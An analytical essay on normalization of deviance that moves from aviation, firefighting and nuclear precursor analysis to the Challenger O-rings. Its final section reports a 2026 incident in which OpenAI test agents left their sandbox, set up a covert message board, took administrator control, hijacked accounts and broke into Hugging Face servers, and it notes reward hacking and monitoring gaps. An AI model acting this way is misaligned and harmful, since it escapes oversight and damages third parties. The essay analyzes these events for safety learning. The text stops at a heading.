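A crash at Bedford, Massachusetts, led to a direct measurement of how common one sign of drift was. On 31 May 2014, two pilots tried to take off in a Gulfstream G-IV business jet with its gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked. The jet ran off the end of the runway and burned, killing all seven people aboard.

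The pilots would have discovered the lock if they had checked before takeoff that the controls moved freely, as the manufacturer required. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), they had made 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs in that aircraft without a complete check.

The investigators thought procedural drift had probably contributed, because a check that never reveals a fault can come to seem unimportant. The two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, so their habits could drift together. One of them was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure crews followed procedures. The company had passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors had not watched the crew fly.

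However, the NTSB could find no figures on how often other business crews skipped the check. It suspected that this crew might not be unusual, and asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out.

NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. The analysts counted a check as complete only if the crew moved every required control surface fully in both directions. Crews made a partial check before 15.62 percent of flights and no check before 2.03 percent. Altogether, they failed to complete the check on 25,381 flights, or 17.66 percent.

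NBAA called this rate "very disturbing". It did not count accidents among these flights, but if one in 1,000 flights without a complete check had crashed, these 379 aircraft would have had about 25 crashes in three years. A skipped check rarely leads to disaster because other things have to go wrong too. At Bedford, the pilots had also forgotten to release the lock, and a mechanism meant to limit power while the lock was on let the throttles move three to four times as far as intended. Even then, the pilots could have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of the captain's first remark that the lock was on.

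Even so, the Bedford crew failed to complete the check more than five times as often as crews in the NBAA sample. The NBAA figure is an average over all flights, so it does not show how many crews had the same habit. If every crew omitted part of the check on about one flight in six, the Bedford pilots' record would have been a rare and possibly useful warning. If one crew in six never completed the check, such a record would have been common among crews that never crashed.

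The sample may understate the true rate, because only about 1 percent of business operators had a program for monitoring flight data, and those operators may be more careful than the rest. But manufacturers described the check in different ways, so some crews may have believed they had completed it.

A high rate of skipped checks is also not the same as drift. Crews failed to complete the check on 17.66 percent of flights up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015, and on 17.58 percent in the next three months. Crews may have drifted away from the procedure in earlier years, but these figures show no further drift.

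The crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80 percent before the accident and 1.47 percent after it, but had risen to 2.03 percent by the end of 2015. Partial checks did not become significantly less common.

### Deliberate noncompliance on ordinary flights

Airlines have collected similar evidence since the 1990s through Line Operations Safety Audits. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record what the crew does, on the understanding that the pilots won't be punished for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 120-90* (2006) compares the audit to a patient's annual physical.

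*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that the company that runs many of these audits has gathered more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. On 49 percent of the flights, the observer recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure. Crews ran through checklists from memory, left out altitude callouts or continued a landing that the rules required them to abandon. Pilots took part voluntarily and knew they were being watched, so they may depart from procedure more often when no one is observing them.

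Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, report a similar rate from 700 flights by the US Air Force's transport command. Observers recorded deliberate noncompliance on 40 percent of them. On 10 percent, the crew failed to catch or correct at least one instance of noncompliance, but this rarely reduced the aircraft's margin of safety.

Deliberate noncompliance does tend to accompany other mistakes. The table gives the airline figures that Werfelman reports.

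| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

Flights in all three groups faced about the same number of outside threats, such as thunderstorms or difficult instructions from controllers, so harder flights do not readily explain the pattern. But skipping a procedure may not cause the other errors, because a careless crew may be prone to both.

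The way observers judge intention could also exaggerate the link. They cannot know what a pilot is thinking, so they may record an omission as deliberate when a crew makes it several times. They could then classify a forgetful crew as noncompliant because it makes many errors.

Even a serious deviation from procedure usually ends safely. On 4 percent of the airline flights, the aircraft was too fast, too slow, descending too quickly or off course shortly before landing. Most airlines require pilots to abandon such an approach, but they did so in only 3 percent of these cases. In 87 percent they continued and landed without incident, and in the other 10 percent they landed long, short or well away from the runway's centerline. Pilots who continue therefore usually see their decision rewarded, much like the ferry captains who sailed in high winds.

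The number of errors also doesn't reliably show where the danger is greatest. In *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) compared audits of three airlines. They counted an error as consequential if it led to another error or put the aircraft in a riskier condition. The last column of this table is the product of their first two figures for each airline.

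| Airline | Errors per flight | Share that were consequential | Consequential errors per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 18% | 0.15 |
| B | 1.9 | 25% | 0.48 |
| C | 2.5 | 7% | 0.18 |

Airline C's crews made the most errors, but airline B's crews made more than twice as many consequential errors as airline C's. Airline C's flights faced the fewest outside threats, which may be why its crews' errors were less often consequential.

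In the audits, deliberate noncompliance made up 17 percent of errors in one fleet and 53 percent in another fleet of the same airline. An industry average may therefore be a poor guide to what is normal in a particular fleet.

Helmreich and colleagues argue that no organization can function safely with "widespread disregard for its rules and procedures". Yet airline crashes are rare, and later observers recorded deliberate departures from procedure on about half of all flights. Perhaps most of those departures were too minor to count as disregard, but then an observer who wants to predict accidents needs a way to pick out the serious ones.

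Organizations can use signs of drift without predicting disasters. Cord and Powell treat deliberate noncompliance as a sign that a procedure may not work well. The Air Force's transport command used its audits to simplify checklists and change procedures, which made sense whether or not any crew would otherwise have crashed.

### Looking for deviance in a fire department

A researcher can also look for normalization without waiting for an accident. Charles Cavnor, a lieutenant in the Dallas Fire Rescue Department, did this in a master's thesis, *Fighting the Fire in Our Own House* (2018). Cavnor set out criteria for normalized deviance and applied them to the department's manuals, operating procedures and reports on past emergencies. He also reviewed almost 2,000 injury claims from a 17-year period.

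Cavnor found no widespread institutionalized deviance in the department's emergency procedures. Investigators who start from a disaster can rarely reach a negative finding like this. However, documents about particular emergencies suggested a trend toward abnormal decisions in rare, high-risk incidents, and Cavnor concluded that drift toward failure was "manifest" in the department and in the fire service generally.

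These findings are compatible, because firefighters can depart from sound procedures under pressure. But the evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for individual lapses. Researchers would have to compare similar emergencies over time to show that the department was drifting. They would also need to know what happened to other departments with the same lapses before concluding that it was drifting toward failure. Cavnor recommended that the department write short reports on everyday incidents and let staff report near misses anonymously. Those records would help show whether the poor decisions were becoming more common.

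### Estimating how close an event came to disaster

In some industries, disasters are so rare that people can learn almost nothing by counting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, has therefore used its Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979 to estimate how close lesser events came to damaging a reactor's core.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts start with the reports that plants must file about failures and other unplanned events, and enter what went wrong into a risk model of the plant. They calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. If the reactor kept running with faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

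An event generally counts as a precursor if its calculated risk of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that risk is at least 1 in 1,000. Most reports describe less serious events. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Reviewers screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24 as potential precursors.

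The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why such estimates are useful. In 2002 workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant at that spot. The lining held and the core was unharmed, so a count of disasters would not include this case.

NRC staff planned to use laboratory studies of the damaged metal to estimate the chance that the lid or the cracked tubes passing through it would have given way. They then had to consider whether the plant's emergency systems would have kept the core cool. To use invented numbers, if there was a 1 in 20 chance of a major leak during the year and a 1 in 10 chance that emergency cooling would then have failed, the corrosion would have added a 1 in 200 chance of core damage, five times the threshold for a significant precursor.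 NRC reported that the staff also included the plant's other faults in their analysis, because faults can be more dangerous in combination than separately.

This method lets investigators give a near miss like Davis-Besse much more weight than a minor fault, without waiting for an accident. But the estimate can only be as accurate as the model, which cannot include a type of failure that nobody has thought of. A lack of accidents does little to confirm the estimate, just as sixty safe crossings were weak evidence that the ferry was safe.

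A precursor is also not necessarily a sign of drift, since equipment can fail at a well-run plant. NRC staff test whether precursors are becoming more or less frequent over the years, but even a clear rise could come from ageing equipment rather than a change in standards.

### From signs to forecasts

Nobody has counted the signs of drift, and the disasters that followed, across a large and representative group of organizations. In an invented example of what such a count could find, 50 of 1,000 organizations will have a disaster. Signs of drift appear in 45 of those 50 and in 380 of the other 950.

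| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of drift | 45 | 380 | 425 |
| No signs | 5 | 570 | 575 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Investigators who study the 50 disasters will find that signs came before 90 percent of them. But an organization with these signs is still unlikely to have a disaster, since only 45 of the 425 organizations with signs have one, or about 11 percent. The percentages differ so much because disasters are uncommon. Safe organizations are less likely to show signs, but there are 19 times as many of them.

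The signs are still informative. Only 5 of the 575 organizations without them have a disaster, which is less than 1 percent, so an organization with signs is about 12 times as likely to have one. But this ratio depends on how many of the 950 safe organizations have signs, here 380, and investigators can't learn that number by studying only disasters. If 855 of the safe organizations had signs, the risk would be 5 percent with or without them, and investigators would have found the same thing in the 50 disasters.

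On these numbers, the strong form of the forecast claim fails, because predicting a disaster at all 425 organizations would be wrong for 380 of them. The weaker form, that drift makes a disaster much more likely, is true in the example, but it is an open question whether it is true of real organizations. The airline audits offer some support by linking deliberate noncompliance to further errors, but they do not track which crews or airlines later crash.

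Observers could make better forecasts by looking only for severe signs, such as a crew that almost never completes a safety check. Suppose severe signs appear in 30 of the 50 organizations that will have a disaster and in 45 of the others. An organization with severe signs then has a 40 percent chance of a disaster, but observers who ignore milder signs will miss 20 of the 50.

An 11 percent chance of a disaster is ample reason to inspect an organization, though it may be a poor reason to close it. The right response depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it could prevent.

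None of these percentages affects the shift claim, which is based on an organization's own records. They don't refute the warrant claim either, although counts like these can be relevant to it. If an organization knew that thousands of similar organizations had relaxed the same standard without harm, it would have some evidence for relaxing its own. How much evidence it had would depend on how similar they were and how bad a failure would be. But some of the 380 may have tested their equipment first, like the ferry company with the tested hull, while others may have been lucky. An observer could tell them apart only by examining the evidence each one had at the time.

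## How can normalization be told from sound updating while the outcome is unknown?

A group can grow less alarmed about a risk because it has learned that the risk is small, or because it has become used to a danger. The two look alike from outside, and NASA's shuttle program had an example of each. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger Commission's report, Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Engineers had studied the failures on special test rigs and apparently fixed many of the causes. If the engines had not improved, the chance of so few failures in the second half would have been about 1 percent, so the engineers had good reason to worry less.

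As safe flights accumulated, NASA also came to accept O-ring erosion. Someone who knew only that concern had fallen could not have told the two cases apart.

### How much a run of safe flights should count

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. By January 1986, 24 shuttles had flown without a loss. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which that record should have moved someone who was unsure which group was right:

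*new odds = old odds × (chance of the record at 1 in 100,000 ÷ chance of the record at 1 in 100)*

At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99999^24, or 0.9998. At 1 in 100, it is 0.99^24, or 0.786. The 24 safe flights are therefore about 1.27 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should then have given the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 a 56 percent chance. The table shows how slowly such evidence builds up.

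| Safe flights in a row | Chance of this record if the risk is 1 in 100 | Factor in favor of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 230 | 10% | 10 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 151 |

At the 1985 pace of nine flights a year, NASA would have needed about 25 years without an accident for its flight record to favor the managers' figure by a factor of ten. A single loss would have been evidence against that figure by a factor of 1,000.

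Even odds were also a generous starting point for the managers' figure. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Someone who therefore gave the managers' figure a 10 percent chance before the first shuttle flight should have raised it only to 12 percent after the 24th. NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

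This calculation favors NASA too much because it treats all safe flights alike, when what happened during them can matter far more than their number. Seven of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered had heat damage or leaking gas at the field joints, where the segments of the booster meet. Suppose that joints dangerous enough to destroy 1 flight in 100 would show such trouble on 30 percent of flights, and that joints as safe as the managers believed would show it on 10 percent. Both percentages are invented, but with them, seven troubled flights out of 23 would favor the engineers' figure by a factor of about 39, far more than the factor of 1.27 by which the number of safe flights favors the managers' figure.

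### How people respond to a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that people often judge a near miss much as they would a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance had averted failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed significantly differently from both.

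A second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students make daily operating decisions on a computer, with payoffs that depended on the results. All the students saw the same data on failures and could consult estimates of wheel damage, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more readily, because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

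However, they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This matters because an engineer who lowers the estimate and then takes more risk has at least updated, whether well or badly, while one who takes more risk at the same estimate has only become more comfortable. A safety office could look for normalization by asking engineers after every incident to estimate the probability of failure and say whether they would go ahead. If they become more willing to go ahead while their estimates stay the same, the group is not learning from evidence.

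Expertise may not protect people from misreading near misses. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports studies of floods and hurricanes in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took less protective action after a near miss. By contrast, AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace health specialists, describes safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad happens.

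One explanation is that people neglect base rates. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021) links risky choices to the extra weight people give to the details of the case in front of them. How people describe the event also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time. After the cold launch of January 1985, for instance, an engineer could truthfully have written either that the second O-ring had held or that the first had failed to seal.

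### What the O-ring data showed before the launch

NASA had better evidence than a count of safe flights, and statisticians have since assessed how informative it was. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) describes a plot that played an important part in the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch. It showed the seven flights with trouble at the field joints, arranged by temperature. The points formed a rough U, with the most affected rings on the coldest flight and one of the warmest, and participants concluded that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the 16 trouble-free flights because they thought these added no information.

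Including those flights changes the conclusion. The four coldest launches, between 53 and 63°F, all had trouble at the field joints, compared with three of the 19 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven troubled launches would include all four of the coldest would be 1 in 253. Using data from all 23 flights, Dalal and his co-authors estimated that a launch at the forecast temperature of 31°F had at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have lowered this minimum to 2 percent.

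The estimate depends on a long extrapolation, because nobody had launched a shuttle below 53°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call it "enormous". A similar calculation in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* shows where the uncertainty enters. It follows one route to disaster through a single joint:

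1. Hot gas erodes the first ring. The fitted curve puts the chance at 95 percent at 31°F, but the data would also fit anything from 50 to almost 100 percent.
2. Gas then blows past that ring. This had happened in 7 of the 24 cases of erosion, or 29 percent.
3. The gas erodes the second ring. This had happened in 2 of those 7 cases, or 29 percent.
4. The eroded second ring fails. This had never happened, so engineers had to judge the chance from their knowledge of the joint.

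The shuttle had six such joints. If the chance at the fourth step was 1 in 10, the risk to the mission was about 5 percent. If it was 1 in 4, the risk was about 11 percent, with a range of 1 to 12 percent after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps. If the second ring was certain to fail, the risk was 39 percent.

These figures strongly support the warrant claim about the Challenger launch. Even a 1 percent risk would have been 1,000 times the managers' estimate, and nobody had evidence that the true risk was lower. The figures give less reason to condemn the earlier decisions to fly, most of which were for launches in warm weather. Still, a 2 percent risk at 60°F, an ordinary morning temperature in Florida, would have been hard to reconcile with the managers' confidence.

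Dalal and colleagues ask, "What would have constituted proof that it was unsafe to launch?" The question fits that evening because NASA seemed to expect Thiokol to prove that the shuttle was not ready. The warrant claim requires less than proof, because great uncertainty about a possibly catastrophic risk can make going ahead unjustified.

### Whether hindsight chose the variable

Everyone who has plotted O-ring damage against temperature since the accident has known that cold was to blame. Hindsight could therefore have biased the choice of temperature as the variable to plot, before any calculation began. The engineers had many other possible causes to consider. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a defense of the Thiokol engineers, explains that trouble appeared in different joints and at different places around each joint. This seemed to implicate the putty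 packed in front of the rings, because its behavior also varied. Its makers had changed the formula after a ban on asbestos, and humidity affected the replacement. The engineers asked for tests of the putty but never got approval. They also suspected the pressure used in the preflight leak check of the rings' seal.

However, participants in the teleconference were openly arguing about temperature before the launch. Roger Boisjoly had suspected temperature was a factor after the cold launch of January 1985, and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, soon tested its effect on the bench. He squeezed a ring between two plates, then moved the plates slightly apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But four full-size motors had fired successfully on test stands at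 47 to 50°F.

The flight data also show roughly when the evidence became strong. By the end of 1984, NASA had recovered boosters from 13 flights, four of which had trouble at the field joints. The two coldest flights were among those four, but that would happen by chance 1 time in 13. After the cold launch in January 1985, the three coldest flights had all had trouble, and the probability of that happening by chance was 1 in 36. It fell to 1 in 253 only when Columbia landed in January 1986, days before the Challenger launch. Even then, someone who had checked ten possible causes would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one pattern that strong by luck.

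An analyst without hindsight would therefore have had little reason to single out temperature in 1984, some reason during 1985 and good reason on the eve of the launch. But the analyst would also have needed the temperatures. Dalal and colleagues describe the seven-flight plot as part of the discussion that night, whereas the Online Ethics Center says the engineers had temperatures for only two of the launches, though they had tried to get more. Staff had not collected temperatures routinely, and a ring can be warmer or colder than the air around it. If the second account is right, nobody in the teleconference could have drawn the plot that now looks obvious, and it would be unfair to blame the engineers for not drawing it. The missing records would, however, be another reason not to launch.

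### Did the group learn the cause, or only survive?

An observer can ask four questions about a relaxed standard before the outcome is known. Feynman's study of the shuttle's main engines shows that this is possible even where nothing has failed. All three engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and he examined them to find out whether the weaknesses behind the booster failure existed elsewhere in NASA. He knew about the Challenger disaster, but he knew of no disaster caused by the engines.

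The first question is whether the group changed its standard because it understood the cause of a problem or only because nothing terrible had happened. A group that understands the cause should be able to predict when the problem will get worse. *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* describes a way to combine such understanding with experience. Engineers first estimate the chance of failure from the physics of the part, then use Bayes' rule to adjust the estimate as tests and flights add evidence.

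The O-rings show how a group can seem to pass this test. NASA's mathematical model of erosion started from sound physics, a jet of hot gas striking the ring, but then assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat. The modelers chose 0.58 because it best fitted data on a similar material, though the data points lay as far as a factor of two above and below the fitted curve. They then adjusted other numbers until the model matched the erosion already seen. "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Feynman wrote. The engineers also had a cause and a remedy for each incident, so a reviewer who asked for an explanation would have heard a good one every time. It would have been better to ask them for a written prediction of the damage on the next flight.

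This test can also reject a sound decision. If a part has worked 1,000 times under the same conditions without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000, even if nobody knows why it works. That is good enough for some purposes. According to the National Academies' analysis, the second O-ring had far fewer than 1,000 successes.

### Would a worse result have tightened the standard?

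Someone who takes good results as evidence of safety must also take bad results as evidence of danger. Suppose an engineer thinks a joint has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and expects a safe joint to return undamaged from 90 percent of flights and an unsafe one from 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, an undamaged joint should lower the engineer's estimate of the chance that it is unsafe to about 12 percent, and a damaged one should raise it to about 56 percent. An engineer who would feel reassured by either result is not using the flights as evidence.

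NASA's treatment of the second ring fails this test. Engineers had come to doubt that the second ring would seal if the first one failed, because the joint flexed at ignition. NASA therefore reclassified the joint as having no backup. But according to the National Academies, NASA management and Thiokol still believed the joint had a backup, because on some flights the first ring had failed and the second had sealed. If the first ring had never failed, they could have cited that as evidence of safety too.

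Looking only at whether some standard became stricter can give the wrong answer, as it did with the leak check. Technicians blew air between the two rings to see whether it escaped. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in and hide a badly seated ring, while high pressure could push the first ring out of place. In April 1985 a shuttle came back with 0.068 inch of erosion in a nozzle joint, more than the previous worst of 0.053 inch. Managers chose 100 pounds per square inch for the next check, although engineers had recommended 200. On the following flight, gas burned through the first ring of a nozzle joint to a depth of 0.171 inch. The engineers calculated that a properly seated ring could lose no more than 0.09 inch, so they concluded that something as small as a hair had kept this one from seating and that the weaker check had missed the fault.

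NASA then responded to a worse result by going back to 200 pounds, and it kept to that stricter standard. The test for sound updating has to concern the decision that exposes people to the risk, because an observer who looked only at the stricter standard would have said NASA passed. But NASA kept flying the shuttle with the same joint, and it waived its launch constraint before every later flight.

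It can also fail in the other direction. The ferry company with the tested hull need not lower its limit after a frightening crossing in 42 knots, because the naval architect's test already covered those conditions.

### Did anyone fix the threshold beforehand?

People who choose a threshold after seeing the results can set it wherever it won't delay the schedule. Feynman gave an example involving the blades of the engines' high-pressure fuel pump. NASA had begun with a rule like the Federal Aviation Administration's, which allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. Under the aviation rule, a cracked blade was a failure.

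Then cracks appeared, the earliest found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. Its defenders called this cautious because one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and the limit was below half of that, 1,900. Feynman replied that two other pumps that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. It was also unknown whether blades were sound up to 1,375 seconds. The previous inspection had been at 1,100, so the crack could have formed at any point in between, and later experiments found one at 1,150. Feynman also noted that a lower limit would have been inconvenient, because Challenger was about to fly with an engine that would be very close to the limit by the end of the flight.

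*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, whose examples include the shuttle, describes a method for optimizing warning thresholds. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer real problems but produces more false alarms. People can weigh that tradeoff more fairly before they know which side of the threshold the next result will fall on.

However, this test would have counted against Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch. That evening they set a limit of 53°F, the ring temperature on the coldest flight so far. Their limit was as improvised as the one for the blades, and damage had already appeared at that point too, but following it would have stopped the launch. A late threshold is suspicious mainly when it permits something that an earlier standard would have forbidden. People who propose a new restriction may just have noticed the danger late.

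### Does the practice survive comparison with the first standard?

The first standard for the booster joints allowed no O-ring damage. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the putty was meant to protect the rings from the heat of the gas.

By 1985 officials were instead comparing the erosion with the depth of cut that made a ring fail in experiments. A ring failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, and the erosion had reached a third of that, which officials called "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

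The reasoning about the pump blades fails the same comparison. In the spirit of the original rule, the first crack at 1,375 seconds should have limited the blades to half that time, about 690 seconds. Officials finally argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, since inspectors could find and replace cracked blades before they broke. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the argument "may in fact be true". Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without losing a blade. But that was a small sample, and nobody had shown that cracks always grew slowly enough. Engineers later reshaped the blades, treated their surface and insulated them, and no cracks appeared after that. If the redesign worked, NASA could sensibly have allowed longer running times again, with much better evidence than it had for the 1,375-second limit.

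The engines' working life shows how comparing practice with the first standard can mislead. NASA had wanted each engine to last for 55 missions. Mechanics had to replace the high-pressure fuel pump after the equivalent of three or four missions and the oxygen pump after five or six, which Feynman put at a tenth of the original specification at most. An observer who looked only at that gap would find a far larger departure than the one in the limit for the blades. But NASA had responded to the shorter life by replacing the pumps more often, at considerable expense. It gave up the savings and convenience it had hoped for, and used the extra maintenance to keep the risk down. The observer has to find out what the first standard protected, and whether the later practice still protects it.

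## What do the months before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions with software tools. Without being told to, the agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

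OpenAI staff had noticed related behavior three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, and each time testing continued or soon resumed. Most of the dates come from a technical report (OpenAI, 2026) and a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), both published on 26 August. The table separates what staff knew at the time from what investigators reconstructed later, because nobody could have acted on facts that had not yet been found in the logs.

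| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw and decided | What investigators learned later |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | No observation on record | Agents began leaving one another messages through an internal service |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Some agents were also using other people's Hugging Face accounts |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before |
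| 4–7 July | The service failed. Responders found an administrator-level intrusion, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July | The repair had left other ways out |
| 8–13 July | No observation on record | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the test. The next day they connected their agents with the break-in | Agents had also entered more of OpenAI's own infrastructure |

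OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

There had also been a near miss. OpenAI agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence linking its agents' May activity on the site to the July break-in. Its account doesn't make clear whether the team that saw forbidden internet access in May knew that this included the activity on Hugging Face.

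### "The benefit of hindsight"

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in the companion post it writes that they "should have". "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" comes close to accepting a warrant claim, that the evidence justified one. The Next Web went further than either text in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might have failed, as the repair in early July did.

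Some of the judgment needs no hindsight. For many of the training experiments in May and June, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. Staff who saw agents doing both were seeing a departure from the designers' expectations, whether or not Hugging Face later came to harm. Staff could not know in May how far the agents would go, and hindsight is most likely to distort a judgment about that.

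### The two employees' emails

On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees say no new security measures followed, according to the reprint in Business Standard (2026).

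OpenAI has since confirmed a gap in its monitoring. Before the incident, it used software to check the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents that its staff used, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. The employees' warrant claim was therefore sound, and the safeguard they had pointed to might have mattered.

It is harder to say how much that would have mattered. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to catch the kinds of behavior that had occurred in the incident. If the current monitors share those improvements, the estimate may be too favorable, because it would test them on the same incident they were tuned to catch. People had also seen the message board about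 six weeks before the break-in, so OpenAI needed to respond better to warnings as well as get more of them.

Like Lochridge's report on the *Titan*, the emails were written before the event but became public because of it. Their value as evidence therefore depends on how many equally worried emails the same executives received about dangers that never materialized. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns.

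### Had a standard shifted?

If OpenAI was normalizing deviance, its staff had come to accept behavior they would once have treated as a reason to stop. The sequence looks like the shuttle program's decision cycle. Staff saw a sign of danger, investigated it and let the tests continue, then did the same after a more serious sign. The early July repair also resembles NASA's fixes between flights, because it dealt with a known fault and restored confidence.

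OpenAI also had a reason to see such behavior as ordinary. It describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the testers did not intend, as a long-standing problem in all current frontier language models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it observed. Staff who had dealt with many harmless cheats might have seen the message board as another one. That would be normalization of deviance, but OpenAI has published nothing showing that the responders reasoned this way.

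The July response is some evidence that standards were not falling steadily. Staff had let the test continue in June, but in July they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Still, OpenAI decided to resume testing within two days of discovering the intrusion, and it was this decision that exposed others to risk.

OpenAI's later review found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model. This trend in the agents' behavior would be evidence of normalization only if staff had known about it and grown more tolerant of it.

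A shift also requires an earlier standard, and OpenAI had one in writing. Its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Several experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models appeared to have reached that level, but their main evidence was the break-in. The definition concerns attacks on many well-defended, real-world systems, whereas what staff are known to have seen before July happened mostly inside OpenAI's own infrastructure.

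The most useful record would list the earlier times agents broke the limits of a test and what staff did each time. If staff had stopped nine out of ten such tests in January and two out of ten in June, for comparable behavior, it would be hard to deny that their standards had shifted. If they had never stopped a test for this reason, OpenAI would be more like the ferry operator who sailed in 40-knot winds from the first day.

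### Who knew about the message board

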